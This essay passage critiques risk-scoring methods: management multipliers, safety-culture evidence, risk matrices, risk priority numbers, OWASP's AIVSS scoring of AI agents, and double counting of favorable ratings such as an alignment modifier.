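The weights w reflect how much each condition matters to that barrier, and they sum to 1. Each Q reflects the condition's grade on this platform. An average grade gives Q = 1. For the worst grade, Q is the barrier's highest plausible failure probability divided by its average one, and for the best grade, Q is the lowest plausible probability divided by the same average.

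On a hypothetical platform, maintenance crews leave a valve in the wrong position 0.2 times a year. A second person checks the valves and misses the mistake with probability 0.1, and a leak test then misses it with probability 0.05. This causes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001 leaks a year. Corrosion causes another 0.004, for a total of 0.005.

Suppose the checker's chance of missing a mistake could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.5, so Q ranges from 0.2 to 5. Time pressure has a weight of 0.5 and the worst grade, the checker's competence has a weight of 0.3 and an average grade, and the paperwork has a weight of 0.2 and the best grade. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.84. This makes the checker's probability of missing the mistake 0.284 and raises the platform's total leak frequency from 0.005 to 0.0068, an increase of 37%.

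An analyst who instead multiplied the platform's whole leak frequency by 2.84 would get 0.0142, an increase of 184%. Most of that increase would come from corrosion leaks, which a rushed valve check doesn't cause.

A global multiplier can also be too small for a particular kind of accident. If the same time pressure makes the leak test 2.84 times as likely to miss the mistake, leaks from misplaced valves become about eight times as frequent, because both barriers get worse and the two increases multiply. Managers can do more harm when more barriers depend on them.

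SoTeRiA (Socio-Technical Risk Analysis), which Mohaghegh and colleagues developed in the late 2000s, adds change over time. It connects models of an organization's culture and practices to the event trees and fault trees of ordinary risk analysis. It can also include feedback, such as managers spending more on training after an accident and less as memories of it fade.

The methods after PRIMA all require more judgments than an audit score does. A BORA analyst has to supply weights, grades and plausible extremes for every barrier, and may get them from the same experts who would have filled in the audit. But some of the judgments concern things people can count, such as how often a second checker misses a wrongly set valve. An outsider can dispute that number without rating the platform's management overall.

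### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

Williams and Hurst tested MANAGER on two companies that ran nearly identical plants holding chlorine and sulphur dioxide. The assessors scored both companies before seeing their accident data. Company A's factor was about 0.9 and Company B's was about 1.7, so the method predicted nearly twice the risk at Company B. A person's yearly risk fell to one in 100,000 at 290 metres from Company A's better-managed plant and at 400 metres from Company B's. A planner who restricted building within those distances would restrict it on almost twice as much land around Company B's plant.

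Company B did have more injuries. Per 1,000 employees, it reported 12.5 against Company A's 8.7 in the year to March 1987, 10.3 against 7.3 in the next year, and 8.0 against 5.9 in early 1991. Williams and Hurst concluded that the data largely supported their prediction, but the ratio is about 1.4 in each period, well short of two. With only two companies, the assessors also had an even chance of guessing the order correctly. Two of the three periods ended about four years before the paper appeared, so most of the injuries probably happened before the audits.

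The factor was supposed to predict major accidents, but the two sites had too few of them to compare. Williams and Hurst compared ordinary injuries instead, arguing that these could stand in for major accidents. They called the evidence "compelling" but acknowledged that someone needed to repeat the test.

Even the larger comparisons cover few sites. *Measures of Safety Management Performance and Attitudes to Safety* (Hurst and colleagues, 1996) used a management audit and an attitude survey at six hazardous sites in four European countries. With six sites, even a correlation of 0.8 would not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. *Leading and lagging* (Payne and colleagues, 2010) used a survey of 7,728 employees to study process-safety incidents, but they worked at only 62 sites, and an analyst has to compare sites rather than employees.

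The most thorough evidence on plant operations is from the US nuclear industry. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a 2010 survey with 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of the country's operating nuclear plants. Staff rated 110 statements on topics such as whether safety took priority over production. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score on 60 of these statements with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. Seven of those measures are shown here. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems.

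| Problem | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings with broader causes | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Power output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

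The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the 11 measures in the same year and with seven in the next. This is evidence that people who work at a plant know something about how well it will run. But the correlations are modest and imprecise. With 63 sites, an observed correlation of −0.27 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to nearly −0.5.

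Although the survey came before the 2011 results, it might have predicted them without adding anything to the plant's own record. Mechanical problems that gave a plant a bad 2010 could have left its staff demoralized that summer and caused more trouble in 2011. Morrow and colleagues didn't test whether the survey improved on the plant's record, and they cautioned that their results couldn't establish cause.

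Workplace accidents were the only measure that did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. At these plants, the survey correlated more strongly with several operational problems than with injuries. This casts some doubt on Williams and Hurst's use of injuries to represent major hazards.

In other industries, researchers have found a link between injuries and safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much their employer values safety. Morrow and colleagues summarize three meta-analyses. Beus and colleagues (2010) found an average correlation of −0.24 with injury rates across 11 studies, and Christian and colleagues (2009) found −0.39 with safety outcomes across six. Clarke (2006) found that the association between better climate and fewer accidents was 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at past accidents and 0.35 in six that followed workers forward.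 The forward-looking result is encouraging, but six studies aren't many, and the accidents were mostly injuries to workers rather than explosions or toxic releases.

None of this supports a factor of 100. The nuclear data allow a rough conversion from correlation to multiplier. In 2010 the sites averaged 1.05 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, with a standard deviation of 1.27. On a straight-line fit, a site one standard deviation below the average survey score would have about 1.5 shutdowns, and a site one standard deviation above it about 0.6, a ratio of 2.6. The same calculation for the next year's allegations gives a ratio of 1.9.

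Factors of two or three are large enough to matter. They may understate the effect of management, since US nuclear plants operate under close supervision and the worst-run chemical plants are unlikely to take part in surveys. But anyone who uses a range of 0.1 to 10 should be able to identify sites near both ends and show the difference in their leak rates.

If the difference exists, it should be easy to see. Suppose an average site has a serious leak once in 100 years. Fifty sites with a management factor of 10 would have about 50 such leaks in a decade, while fifty sites with a factor of 0.1 would have about one every 20 years. API or its members could look for this difference by pooling audit scores with leak records. Kaley credits risk-based inspection with greatly reducing leaks over 30 years, but planning inspections by risk could have had the same success with the management factor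 fixed at 1.

### Culture as a component

Some safety researchers object to using a culture factor at all. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety emerges from how people, machines and organizations interact, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. On this view, culture isn't a component with a failure rate, and an analyst can't expect a given amount of it to have the same effect everywhere. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that an AI model's good results on alignment tests are necessary for responsible design but don't establish that the larger system is safe.

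Kroll and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots weren't told about, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for suppressing many of the safety activities around the subsystem. That pressure caused harm through one subsystem and what pilots knew about it, rather than by making every part of the aircraft somewhat more likely to fail. A general score for Boeing's management would not have identified either problem.

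The objection is strong against a site-wide multiplier but weaker against methods such as SAM and BORA, in which the same policy can greatly affect one failure and have no effect on another. Those methods can still miss an interaction that nobody thought to model, but event trees in general have this limitation, and engineers continue to use them for pumps.

Williams and Hurst's reply, which applies even to the simple multiplier, is that analysts who use generic failure rates without a management factor are assuming that every site has average management. Leaving the factor out is the same as setting it to 1. If an inspector has found that a plant ignores its alarms and postpones its repairs, 1 is probably too low, and an analyst who uses it anyway has made a judgment about management without defending it.

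The reply is correct, but it doesn't help much with choosing a different factor. If an audit score has no known relationship to leaks at similar sites, 1 may still be the best single estimate, because the generic rate is at least an average of real events. The analyst can report how the result would change if the factor were 0.5 or 2, and can look for the specific repairs and alarms that worried the inspector. If operators ignore alarms, the analyst needs to raise the failure probabilities that the event tree already includes for alarm responses meant to prevent an accident.

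## What a rating can and cannot mean as a number

The API formula turns an audit score into a factor between 0.1 and 10, and the agent company's table turns the word "good" into 0.3. Both numbers began as someone's opinion about which category a site or system belonged in. The kind of scale behind such a number determines what an analyst can do with it.

An ordinal scale gives the order of values but not the size of the differences between them. "Good" is better than "fair", but by an unspecified amount. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°, which have a different ratio. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

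| Scale | Example | Harmless changes of label | Arithmetic that makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | "Poor", "fair", "good" | Any that keep the order | Comparing, counting, medians |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Also differences and averages |
| Ratio | Dollars, leaks per year | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also ratios and products |

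A modifier has to come from a ratio scale, because an analyst who multiplies a risk by 0.3 is claiming that it is 30% of what it was. The reviewer's rating is only ordinal. Suppose the company knows only that "good" services have less trouble than "fair" ones. It could assign 0.6 to "fair" and 0.3 to "good", or 0.99 and 0.98. Both pairs are consistent with the ratings, but the expected loss for the "good" service is $3 million with the first pair and $9.8 million with the second.

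### Changing the labels

Many schemes multiply ratings together, which is a problem even when only a ranking is needed. Suppose two hazards are each rated low, medium or high for likelihood and for severity. Hazard A is medium on both, while hazard B has low likelihood and high severity.

| Labels for low, medium, high | A (medium × medium) | B (low × high) | Worse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 | A |
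| 1, 2, 10 | 4 | 10 | B |
| 3, 2, 1 (low numbers are worse) | 4 | 3 | B |

All three sets of labels keep the order of the words, and the judgments about both hazards are the same, but the ranking of the hazards changes with the labels. This can't happen when we change the units of a real quantity. Converting dollars to cents, for example, multiplies every expected loss by 100, so their order stays the same.

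When ratings are added or averaged, the ranking can depend on which numbers stand for low, medium and high. If A is rated medium and medium, and B low and high, their sums tie at 4 under the labels 1, 2, 3, but B scores 11 to A's 4 under 1, 2, 10. Similarly, if three reviewers rate one hazard medium, medium, medium and another low, low, high, the first has the higher average under 1, 2, 3 (2 against 1.67) and the lower one under 1, 2, 10 (2 against 4). The median ratings are medium for the first hazard and low for the second under any labels that keep the order.

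The third row of the table reflects actual practice. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarizes a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that scored risks using matrices. Five gave the worst hazards the lowest numbers, and the rest gave them the highest.

Some rankings hold under any positive numbers that keep the order of the ratings. If one hazard is rated at least as bad as another on both likelihood and severity, its product is at least as large, because neither of its numbers is smaller. If one hazard is worse on likelihood and the other on severity, an analyst who can number the two scales separately can always choose numbers that put either hazard first.

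### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a color, usually green for acceptable, yellow for "keep watching" and red for unacceptable. Hospitals, armies, water utilities and oil companies use them. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox worked out how far the colors can agree with probability times severity. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains his argument step by step.

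Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1. Cox's minimum requirement, which he called weak consistency, is that every hazard in a red cell has a higher risk than every hazard in a green one. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green cell. Hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher severity must be offset by a lower probability. The curve through the middle of a shared edge would pass through both cells, leaving part of the green cell above it, where risk is higher, and part of the red cell below it.

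A red cell also can't be in the row for the lowest likelihood or the column for the lowest severity if those categories reach down to zero, because the cells there include hazards with almost no risk. A matrix whose lowest likelihood category starts at, say, one in a million could have a red cell in that row.

Cox added two more requirements. A small worsening of a hazard shouldn't take it straight from green to red, and cells that cover similar risks should have the same color, at least at the extremes. Only one coloring of a three-by-three matrix meets all of his requirements. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right corner is red, and the other three cells are yellow. This makes an unlikely catastrophe green, which few safety managers would accept. Most of the papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined used logically inconsistent colorings.

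Even this matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order. With categories that each cover a third of the scale, a hazard with probability 0.35 and severity 0.35 is yellow, and its risk is 0.12. A hazard with probability 0.95 and severity 0.3 is green, though its risk is 0.285, more than twice as high.

Ratings can even do worse than chance. Cox considered hazards whose probability falls as their severity rises, in a two-by-two matrix that rates a hazard high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75, that "high" means above 0.5, and that risk is probability times severity. A hazard with probability 0.65 and severity 0.1 is rated medium, with a risk of 0.065, while one with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, with a risk of 0.14. Every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, because the product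 of two numbers with a fixed sum grows as they get closer together, and the hazards with the closest numbers are all in the low cell. Someone who used the matrix to pick the greater risk from a medium hazard and a low one would be wrong every time.

Wide categories cause a different kind of error. In one matrix in JPT's summary, a probability of 10% to 20% scores 4 and one above 40% scores 6. A loss of $5 million to $20 million scores 5 and anything larger scores 6. If an analyst multiplies the scores, a 15% chance of losing $50 billion gets 24 and a 45% chance of losing $6 million gets 30, even though the expected loss is $7.5 billion for the first and $2.7 million for the second.

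The rule for combining the scores also affects how risks rank. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, discusses a US Army matrix that weights likelihood by 0.4 and consequence by 0.6, with no explanation of either number. Its printed formula multiplies the two weighted scores, but the values in its cells are their sums. Multiplying would make the weights irrelevant to the ranking, because they would scale every cell by the same 0.24. The sum ranks a catastrophe that almost never happens (2.8) above a serious event that is merely unlikely (2.6), while multiplying the unweighted scores reverses the order (4 and 6).

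The colors in a risk matrix also can't be added up. Fifty green hazards might together be worse than one red one, and the matrix doesn't show whether they are. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns against using a matrix to decide whether a system meets a numerical risk target, partly because a matrix rates hazards one at a time. That alone rules out reading an expected loss from a matrix, because an expected loss is a sum over scenarios.

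### Risk priority numbers

In failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers often use, a team lists the ways a product or process can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

A failure with severity 10, occurrence 3 and detection 2 has a risk priority number of 60, the product of the three ratings. A failure with severity 2, occurrence 5 and detection 6 also gets 60, though it might be only a rattle in a door while the first might kill someone. Raising any rating from 1 to 2 doubles the number, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 11%, regardless of how much the actual risk has changed. Suppose each step in occurrence stands for a tenfold increase in frequency. A failure that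 moves from 5 to 6 then causes ten times as much harm, but its risk priority number rises by only a fifth.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. That advice is sound where there is data, but without data a team might just replace a rating of 6 with a guess of 0.01. The guess has a meaning that someone can check, but it may be no better informed than the rating.

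### When crude scores get the order right

The best defense of ratings is that people often need only a ranking, and may be better at ranking than at estimating magnitudes, as the ammonia teams were.

How often a ranking can be trusted depends on how often the likelihood and severity ratings agree. Suppose hazards are rated low, medium or high on each, with every combination equally common. In two out of nine random pairs, on average, one hazard is in a higher category on both ratings, so its risk is higher if the ratings are correct. In four, the hazards tie on one rating and differ on the other, so the ranking is probably right. In two the ratings conflict, and in one they are identical. Crude scores do well under these assumptions, and better still if likely hazards also tend to be severe. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox called matrices potentially very useful when probability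 and consequence rise together. But he thought the opposite pattern might be common in practice, as it will be wherever people have already worked to make the worst accidents rare.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the defense on 12 infections that a patient could catch from donated blood in Canada, from HIV to mostly harmless viruses. This should have been a hard case for it, because the correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. The matrix still put the categories in the right order. The two hazards it rated medium had calculated risks of 40 and 90, and the highest risk among those it rated low was 3. Vatanpour and colleagues got the reversal that Cox described only when they generated artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the real ones.

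The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the two medium hazards were far above the rest and the matrix used wide, logarithmic categories. Within the low category, risks varied a thousandfold. The "true" risks also depend on ratings, because Vatanpour and colleagues scored severity by judgment, from 10 to 100,000. With those scores, the risk from Epstein-Barr virus is 900 times the risk from HIV. That order is fairly safe, because HIV's severity score would have to be about 900 times higher to change it. Other comparisons in the set are closer and could easily change.

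If a company avoided the arithmetic by asking reviewers for one overall rating of risk, it couldn't treat the answer as an expected loss. In *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*, Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues (2016) had ten people rate 105 possible security incidents for probability, severity and risk. Probability and severity added together explained 54% or 38% of the variance in the risk ratings, depending on how the raters expressed risk. Including their product explained only about two percentage points more. Sommestad and colleagues took this as an argument for giving people procedures, such as matrices, that combine probability and severity for them.

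Matrices don't help readers much either. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a redesigned matrix whose cells grow as the risk increases. Members of the public who used it to decide which risk was worse got 11 of 18 questions right. If each question compared two risks, they would have got about nine right by guessing.

Scoring can nonetheless beat unaided intuition. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) argues that simple linear models can do so if someone checks their predictions against what happens. Most risk scores aren't checked this way. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel couldn't find any published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions about risk.

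Even a correct ranking can be a poor guide to spending. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, pointed out that the top items on a priority list may not be the best set to buy when their uncertain benefits are correlated. If the two highest-ranked security measures both work only against stolen passwords, a company that buys just those two has no protection against other attacks. It might have done better to buy the first and a lower-ranked measure that works against a different attack.

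### Scoring AI agents

AIVSS is a scoring system for AI agents from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS combines most of the operations discussed so far, so it is worth going through in full.

An AIVSS assessor starts with a vulnerability's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws from 0 to 10. The assessor answers standard questions about how an attacker could reach the flaw, what access the attack needs and what damage it would do. The CVSS calculator finds the group of flaws with similar answers, takes the score that experts gave that group, and subtracts a little if this flaw is milder than the group's worst case. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are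 High, and 9.0 or above are Critical. The score reflects expert judgment of severity and doesn't include the probability of an attack or the loss in dollars.

The assessor then rates ten traits of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). They are autonomy, access to tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. If B is the CVSS score, S the sum of the ten ratings, T a threat multiplier and M a mitigation factor, then

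AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (S/10) × T] × M.

The traits raise the CVSS score part of the way to 10. T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. M is 1 if mitigations are weak or missing, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

A flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 is 5 points below the maximum of 10. If the agent's traits sum to 8 and there is a known method of attack, the traits add 5 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 3.88 points, which raises the score to 8.9, or High. Strong mitigations lower it to 8.88 × 0.67 = 5.9, or Medium.

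OWASP warns in the document that AIVSS scores are ordinal, that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 is not the same as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and that users should not average scores across findings. This is good advice, but the formula is inconsistent with it, because S/10 is the average of ten ordinal ratings.

Suppose one agent has all ten traits partially, and another has four fully and six not at all. With a CVSS score of 5.0, a known method of attack and no mitigations, the first agent scores 7.4 and the second 6.9 when "partial" counts as 0.5. If "partial" counts as 0.2, which still lies between absent and full, the first agent drops to 6.0 and the second stays at 6.9. OWASP tells users to ignore decimals within a band but to act on differences that cross from one band to another. In this example, the choice of 0.5 for "partial" put the first agent in a higher band than the second.

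The defense from agreement also rarely applies to a sum of ten ratings, because it requires one agent to rate at least as high as the other on all ten traits. If the traits were independent and each rating equally common, that would happen in only about 3% of pairs. Real traits are probably correlated, since an agent with many tools is often autonomous too, so the share should be higher. But in most comparisons, the sum offsets a higher rating on one trait against a lower rating on another. OWASP gave opacity and self-modification the same weight, so half a point of one counts as much as half a point of the other.

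The formula also makes the severity of the flaw matter less as the trait sum rises. With a trait sum of 8 and a known method of attack, a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 1.0 gets an AIVSS score of 8.0, and a critical one with a CVSS score of 9.0 gets 9.8. OWASP presents this as a strength, since a weak flaw in a powerful agent can do real damage. In its ten worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven of the ten are rated Critical, and users who follow OWASP's advice have to treat those seven as equal.

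Changes between versions show how loosely the judgments determine the score. In the OWASP document for an earlier version, the score was the average of the CVSS score and the trait sum, multiplied by T, and the suggested T for a flaw with no known exploit was 0.91 instead of 0.5. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security study of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, ranked 48 threats using version 0.5, which also averages the two. An attack that plants misleading text for the agent to read had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a trait sum of 6.5, so it scored 7.2 (High). Reusing a payment authorization across several agents had 8.9 and 5.0, so it scored 6.7 (Medium). The study demonstrated attacks only for the eight threats rated High, so it did not demonstrate the second one. With the same inputs, the version 0.8 formula gives both threats 9.4.

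The mitigation factor is the part of AIVSS most like the agent company's 0.3. OWASP says the factor goes no lower than 0.67 because no mitigation can remove all the risk that an agent's traits add. It calls this value a "provisional anchor", set by consensus among the designers, and plans to adjust it as organizations report how well their mitigations work. But the value already has a large effect on scores. Strong mitigations reduce even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw that has them can be rated High, however severe it is. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor to which the traits add, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, so the final score can fall below that floor. In OWASP's example of an attacker who takes over an agent's tools, the CVSS score is 9.4 and the AIVSS score is 9.9, which strong mitigations would reduce to 6.6.

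Reducing the score by a third doesn't mean reducing the risk by a third. A control that stops 99 attacks in 100 and one that stops half could both count as strong if they work reliably, and both would get 0.67. The score is still useful as a record of what the assessor thought. OWASP advises users to find which traits contribute most to a high score and restrict those, for example by taking away tools or adding human approval. Users need only the ten separate ratings to do this.

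AIVSS has no trait for whether the agent pursues its developers' aims. If the agent company's reviewer persuaded an assessor to count good alignment as a strong mitigation, the example flaw's score would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. Neither score measures how often incidents happen or how much money they lose, so this one-third drop would not by itself justify cutting the company's $10 million expected loss by a third.

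## Double counting

Double counting means letting the same information change an estimate more than once. Suppose the agent company solves its scale problem by following thousands of services for several years, and finds that those rated "good" have 0.3 times as many serious incidents as the rest. Multiplying the base estimate of 1% by this measured ratio can still give the wrong answer, because the 1% may already reflect some of what the reviewer knows.

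Double counting can happen in three ways. The data behind the base estimate may come largely from services that were also well aligned. Two modifiers with different names may measure the same thing. Or the reviewer may see the base estimate first and let it influence the rating. Double counting makes the risk look too low when the evidence is favorable and too high when it is unfavorable.

### Good management already in the data

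A generic failure rate already reflects how well managers ran the plants it was calculated from. If those plants averaged an audit score of 70%, a plant that scores 70% is typical of the data and its management factor should be 1. API's formula treats 50% as typical whatever the plants in the data scored, so it gives this plant a factor of 0.4. If every plant in the data had scored 70%, the formula would predict 40 leaks for every 100 that those plants actually had.

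An analyst who knows the average score a of the plants in the data can instead use

M = 10^(0.02(a − s)).

With an average of 70%, a plant that scores 70% gets a factor of 1 and one that scores 50% gets 2.5. The correction doesn't change the ranking of plants, so an inspector who only compares them would never notice the original error. Without the correction, though, a planner who needs actual leak frequencies would get every plant's wrong by a factor of 2.5.

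The overlap can also be partial. Suppose 80% of the services behind the agent company's 1% would have been rated "good". If the other services have incidents at a rate r, then

0.8 × 0.3r + 0.2 × r = 1%,

so r is 2.27%, and the "good" services have incidents at 0.68% a year. The right modifier is 0.68, for an expected loss of $6.8 million instead of $3 million. In general, if k is the ratio of incidents at "good" services to incidents at the rest, and q is the share of "good" services in the data, the modifier is k / (qk + 1 − q). It equals k when none of the services in the data are "good" and 1 when all of them are.

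### One condition under two names

SPAR-H analysts rate stress and available time separately. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014) point out in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* that the method's guidelines put time pressure under both. An analyst who follows the guidelines could penalize a rushed crew twice for the same lack of time. Problems with written procedures can also be counted twice. A missing procedure has a multiplier of 50, while failure to use procedures belongs under "work processes", where the worst rating has a multiplier of 5. A crew with no procedure can't use one, so the analyst has to choose between 50, 5 and their product, 250.

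Better definitions would help, and Laumann and Rasmussen suggest narrowing "stress" to the fear of harm. But some factors would still occur together because one causes another, as when a shortage of time makes people anxious. *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* (Boring, 2010) measures how closely SPAR-H ratings correlated across 651 subtasks from 82 incident reports by US nuclear plants. *Inter-relationships between performance shaping factors for human reliability analysis* (Park, Jung and Kim, 2019) does the same for 64 events at Korean plants in which operators made errors. It also analyzes an experiment in which six crews each worked through six simulated accident scenarios.

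| Correlation between | US reports, diagnosis | US reports, action | Korean reports | Korean simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available time and stress | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Stress and complexity | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Available time and complexity | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

Time and stress are closely related in the reports but almost unrelated in the simulator, where stress was measured as the workload operators felt. One possible reason is that investigators write reports after something has gone wrong, and may assume that a crew short of time was also stressed. The samples are also small. Lack of time contributed to only 10 of the 64 Korean events, and the simulator experiment had only 36 runs. Boring offered the US figures as an example of SPAR-H ratings, since the reports didn't have to describe human performance in detail.

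Two factors can be correlated without being double counted. Suppose researchers measured the effects of complexity and stress, each while holding the other constant. If the effects multiply, an analyst could use both multipliers, however often the two conditions occur together. But if the multiplier of 5 for high complexity came from tasks that were also stressful, it already includes some of the effect of stress, and applying the stress multiplier as well would count that part twice.

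Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, estimated how much difference this would make. Let x be the multiplier for complexity alone and ρ its correlation with stress. If both multipliers follow normal distributions with the same spread and an average of 1, a task with complexity x has an expected stress multiplier of 1 + ρ(x − 1). The two together have to produce the fivefold increase in errors:

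x × [1 + ρ(x − 1)] = 5.

x is 2.59 with the Korean correlation of 0.59, and would fall to the square root of 5, or 2.24, with a correlation of 1. The same calculation applies to stress, so a task that is both highly complex and extremely stressful gets a combined multiplier of 2.59 × 2.59 = 6.7, compared with SPAR-H's 25.

The correction depends on how accurate the correlation is. With the correlation of 0.15 that Boring found for diagnosis in the US reports, the combined multiplier would be about 13. It also isn't clear whether SPAR-H needs this correction. Its multipliers derive from the 1983 handbook, and Takao and colleagues note that the origin of the handbook's data is unclear, so an analyst can't tell whether the multiplier of 5 for complexity already includes some of the effect of stress.

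### When ratings can be multiplied

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, shows exactly what an analyst has to assume before multiplying two ratings. Take the hypothesis that a service will have a serious incident this year. Suppose reviewers rate as "good" 30% of the services that go on to have an incident and 90% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of a "good" rating is then 0.3 / 0.9, or 1/3, meaning that the rating is a third as probable if an incident is coming as it is otherwise. With two ratings,

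odds after = odds before × LR(first rating) × LR(second rating, given the first).

The last term compares how often the second reviewer says "good" for services heading for an incident and for safe ones, counting only services that the first reviewer rated "good". It equals the second rating's ordinary likelihood ratio if the ratings are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that within each of the two groups, the first reviewer's rating doesn't help to predict the second's.

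A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. If both reviewers say "good" and their ratings are independent in this sense, the odds fall to 1 to 891, a probability of 0.11%. If the second reviewer copies the first, the second rating adds no information, and the probability is 0.34%. Most real pairs of reviewers will fall between these two cases. If the second reviewer agrees with 60% of the first's mistaken "good" ratings and 95% of the correct ones, the last term is 0.63 and the probability is 0.21%.

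Two competent reviewers will usually agree because they are responding to the same facts, and this agreement is harmless unless they also make the same mistakes. To find out whether they do, the company would have to check how often both reviewers had approved services that went on to have incidents. At an incident rate of 1% a year, it would take about 5,000 service-years to collect 50 incidents. The Korean reports are similarly limited because every event in them involved an operator error. They show which conditions occur together when operators fail, but applying the rule also requires knowing how often those conditions occur together when operators succeed.

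### The EPA's modifying factor

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to deal with overlapping factors in setting reference doses for toxic chemicals. A reference dose is an amount that people could take in every day for life without appreciable risk. To set one, assessors divide a dose from a study, often of animals, by several uncertainty factors. These are usually 10 each and account for problems such as differences between animals and people, variation among people, and missing studies. Assessors could also apply a "modifying factor" for uncertainties that the other factors didn't cover. Its size depended mainly on professional judgment.

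In EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002), a technical panel recommended that the agency stop using the modifying factor. The panel found no clear definition of when to use it, and thought that the uncertainty factor for missing data already served its purpose. The panel found only seven uses of the modifying factor in the agency's database, which held nearly 400 reference values by a 1996 count. The reasons for using it varied, but other factors could have covered all of them. Assessors could describe any remaining doubts in the written part of the assessment.

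The panel argued that the factor was redundant and undefined. It did not show that anyone had counted the same gap twice in those seven cases, but its weaker finding was enough to justify dropping the factor. Nobody can check whether a modifier overlaps with another term when the modifier's scope is undefined. The agent company's 0.3 is open to the same criticism. If the event tree already includes a probability that the agent will misuse its access when it has the chance, that term covers alignment, and a separate alignment modifier counts it again.

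The same panel dealt with a clearer overlap. A 1996 law told the EPA to add a tenfold margin for infants and children when setting pesticide limits, unless reliable data justified a different one. But assessors could already divide the dose by up to 10 if studies of reproduction and prenatal development were missing. Applying both factors for the same missing studies could divide it by 100. The panel concluded that the existing factors, properly applied, would be adequate in most cases.

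It also recommended a limit of 3,000 on the product of all the uncertainty factors, partly because they overlap. Five factors of 10 would otherwise give 100,000. The limit is easy to apply but doesn't identify the overlap. Three factors of 10 for a chemical give 1,000, which is under the limit even if all three cover the same problem.

When the EPA counts the same gap in the data twice, it sets the permitted dose too low, which costs money but protects people. Counting a favorable alignment rating twice lowers the estimated risk without making anyone safer. A regulator can therefore tolerate some overlap among safety margins, but the same overlap among favorable alignment ratings would be dangerous.

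### A reviewer who has seen the estimate

The company's reviewer might read the analysts' report before examining the agent. Suppose similar services have an average risk of 3% a year and the report estimates 1% for this one. The reviewer takes the low estimate as a sign that the service is safe, interprets ambiguous logs favorably, and rates the agent "good". The analysts then multiply the 1% by 0.3 because of that rating, so whatever lowered the estimate to 1% is counted twice.

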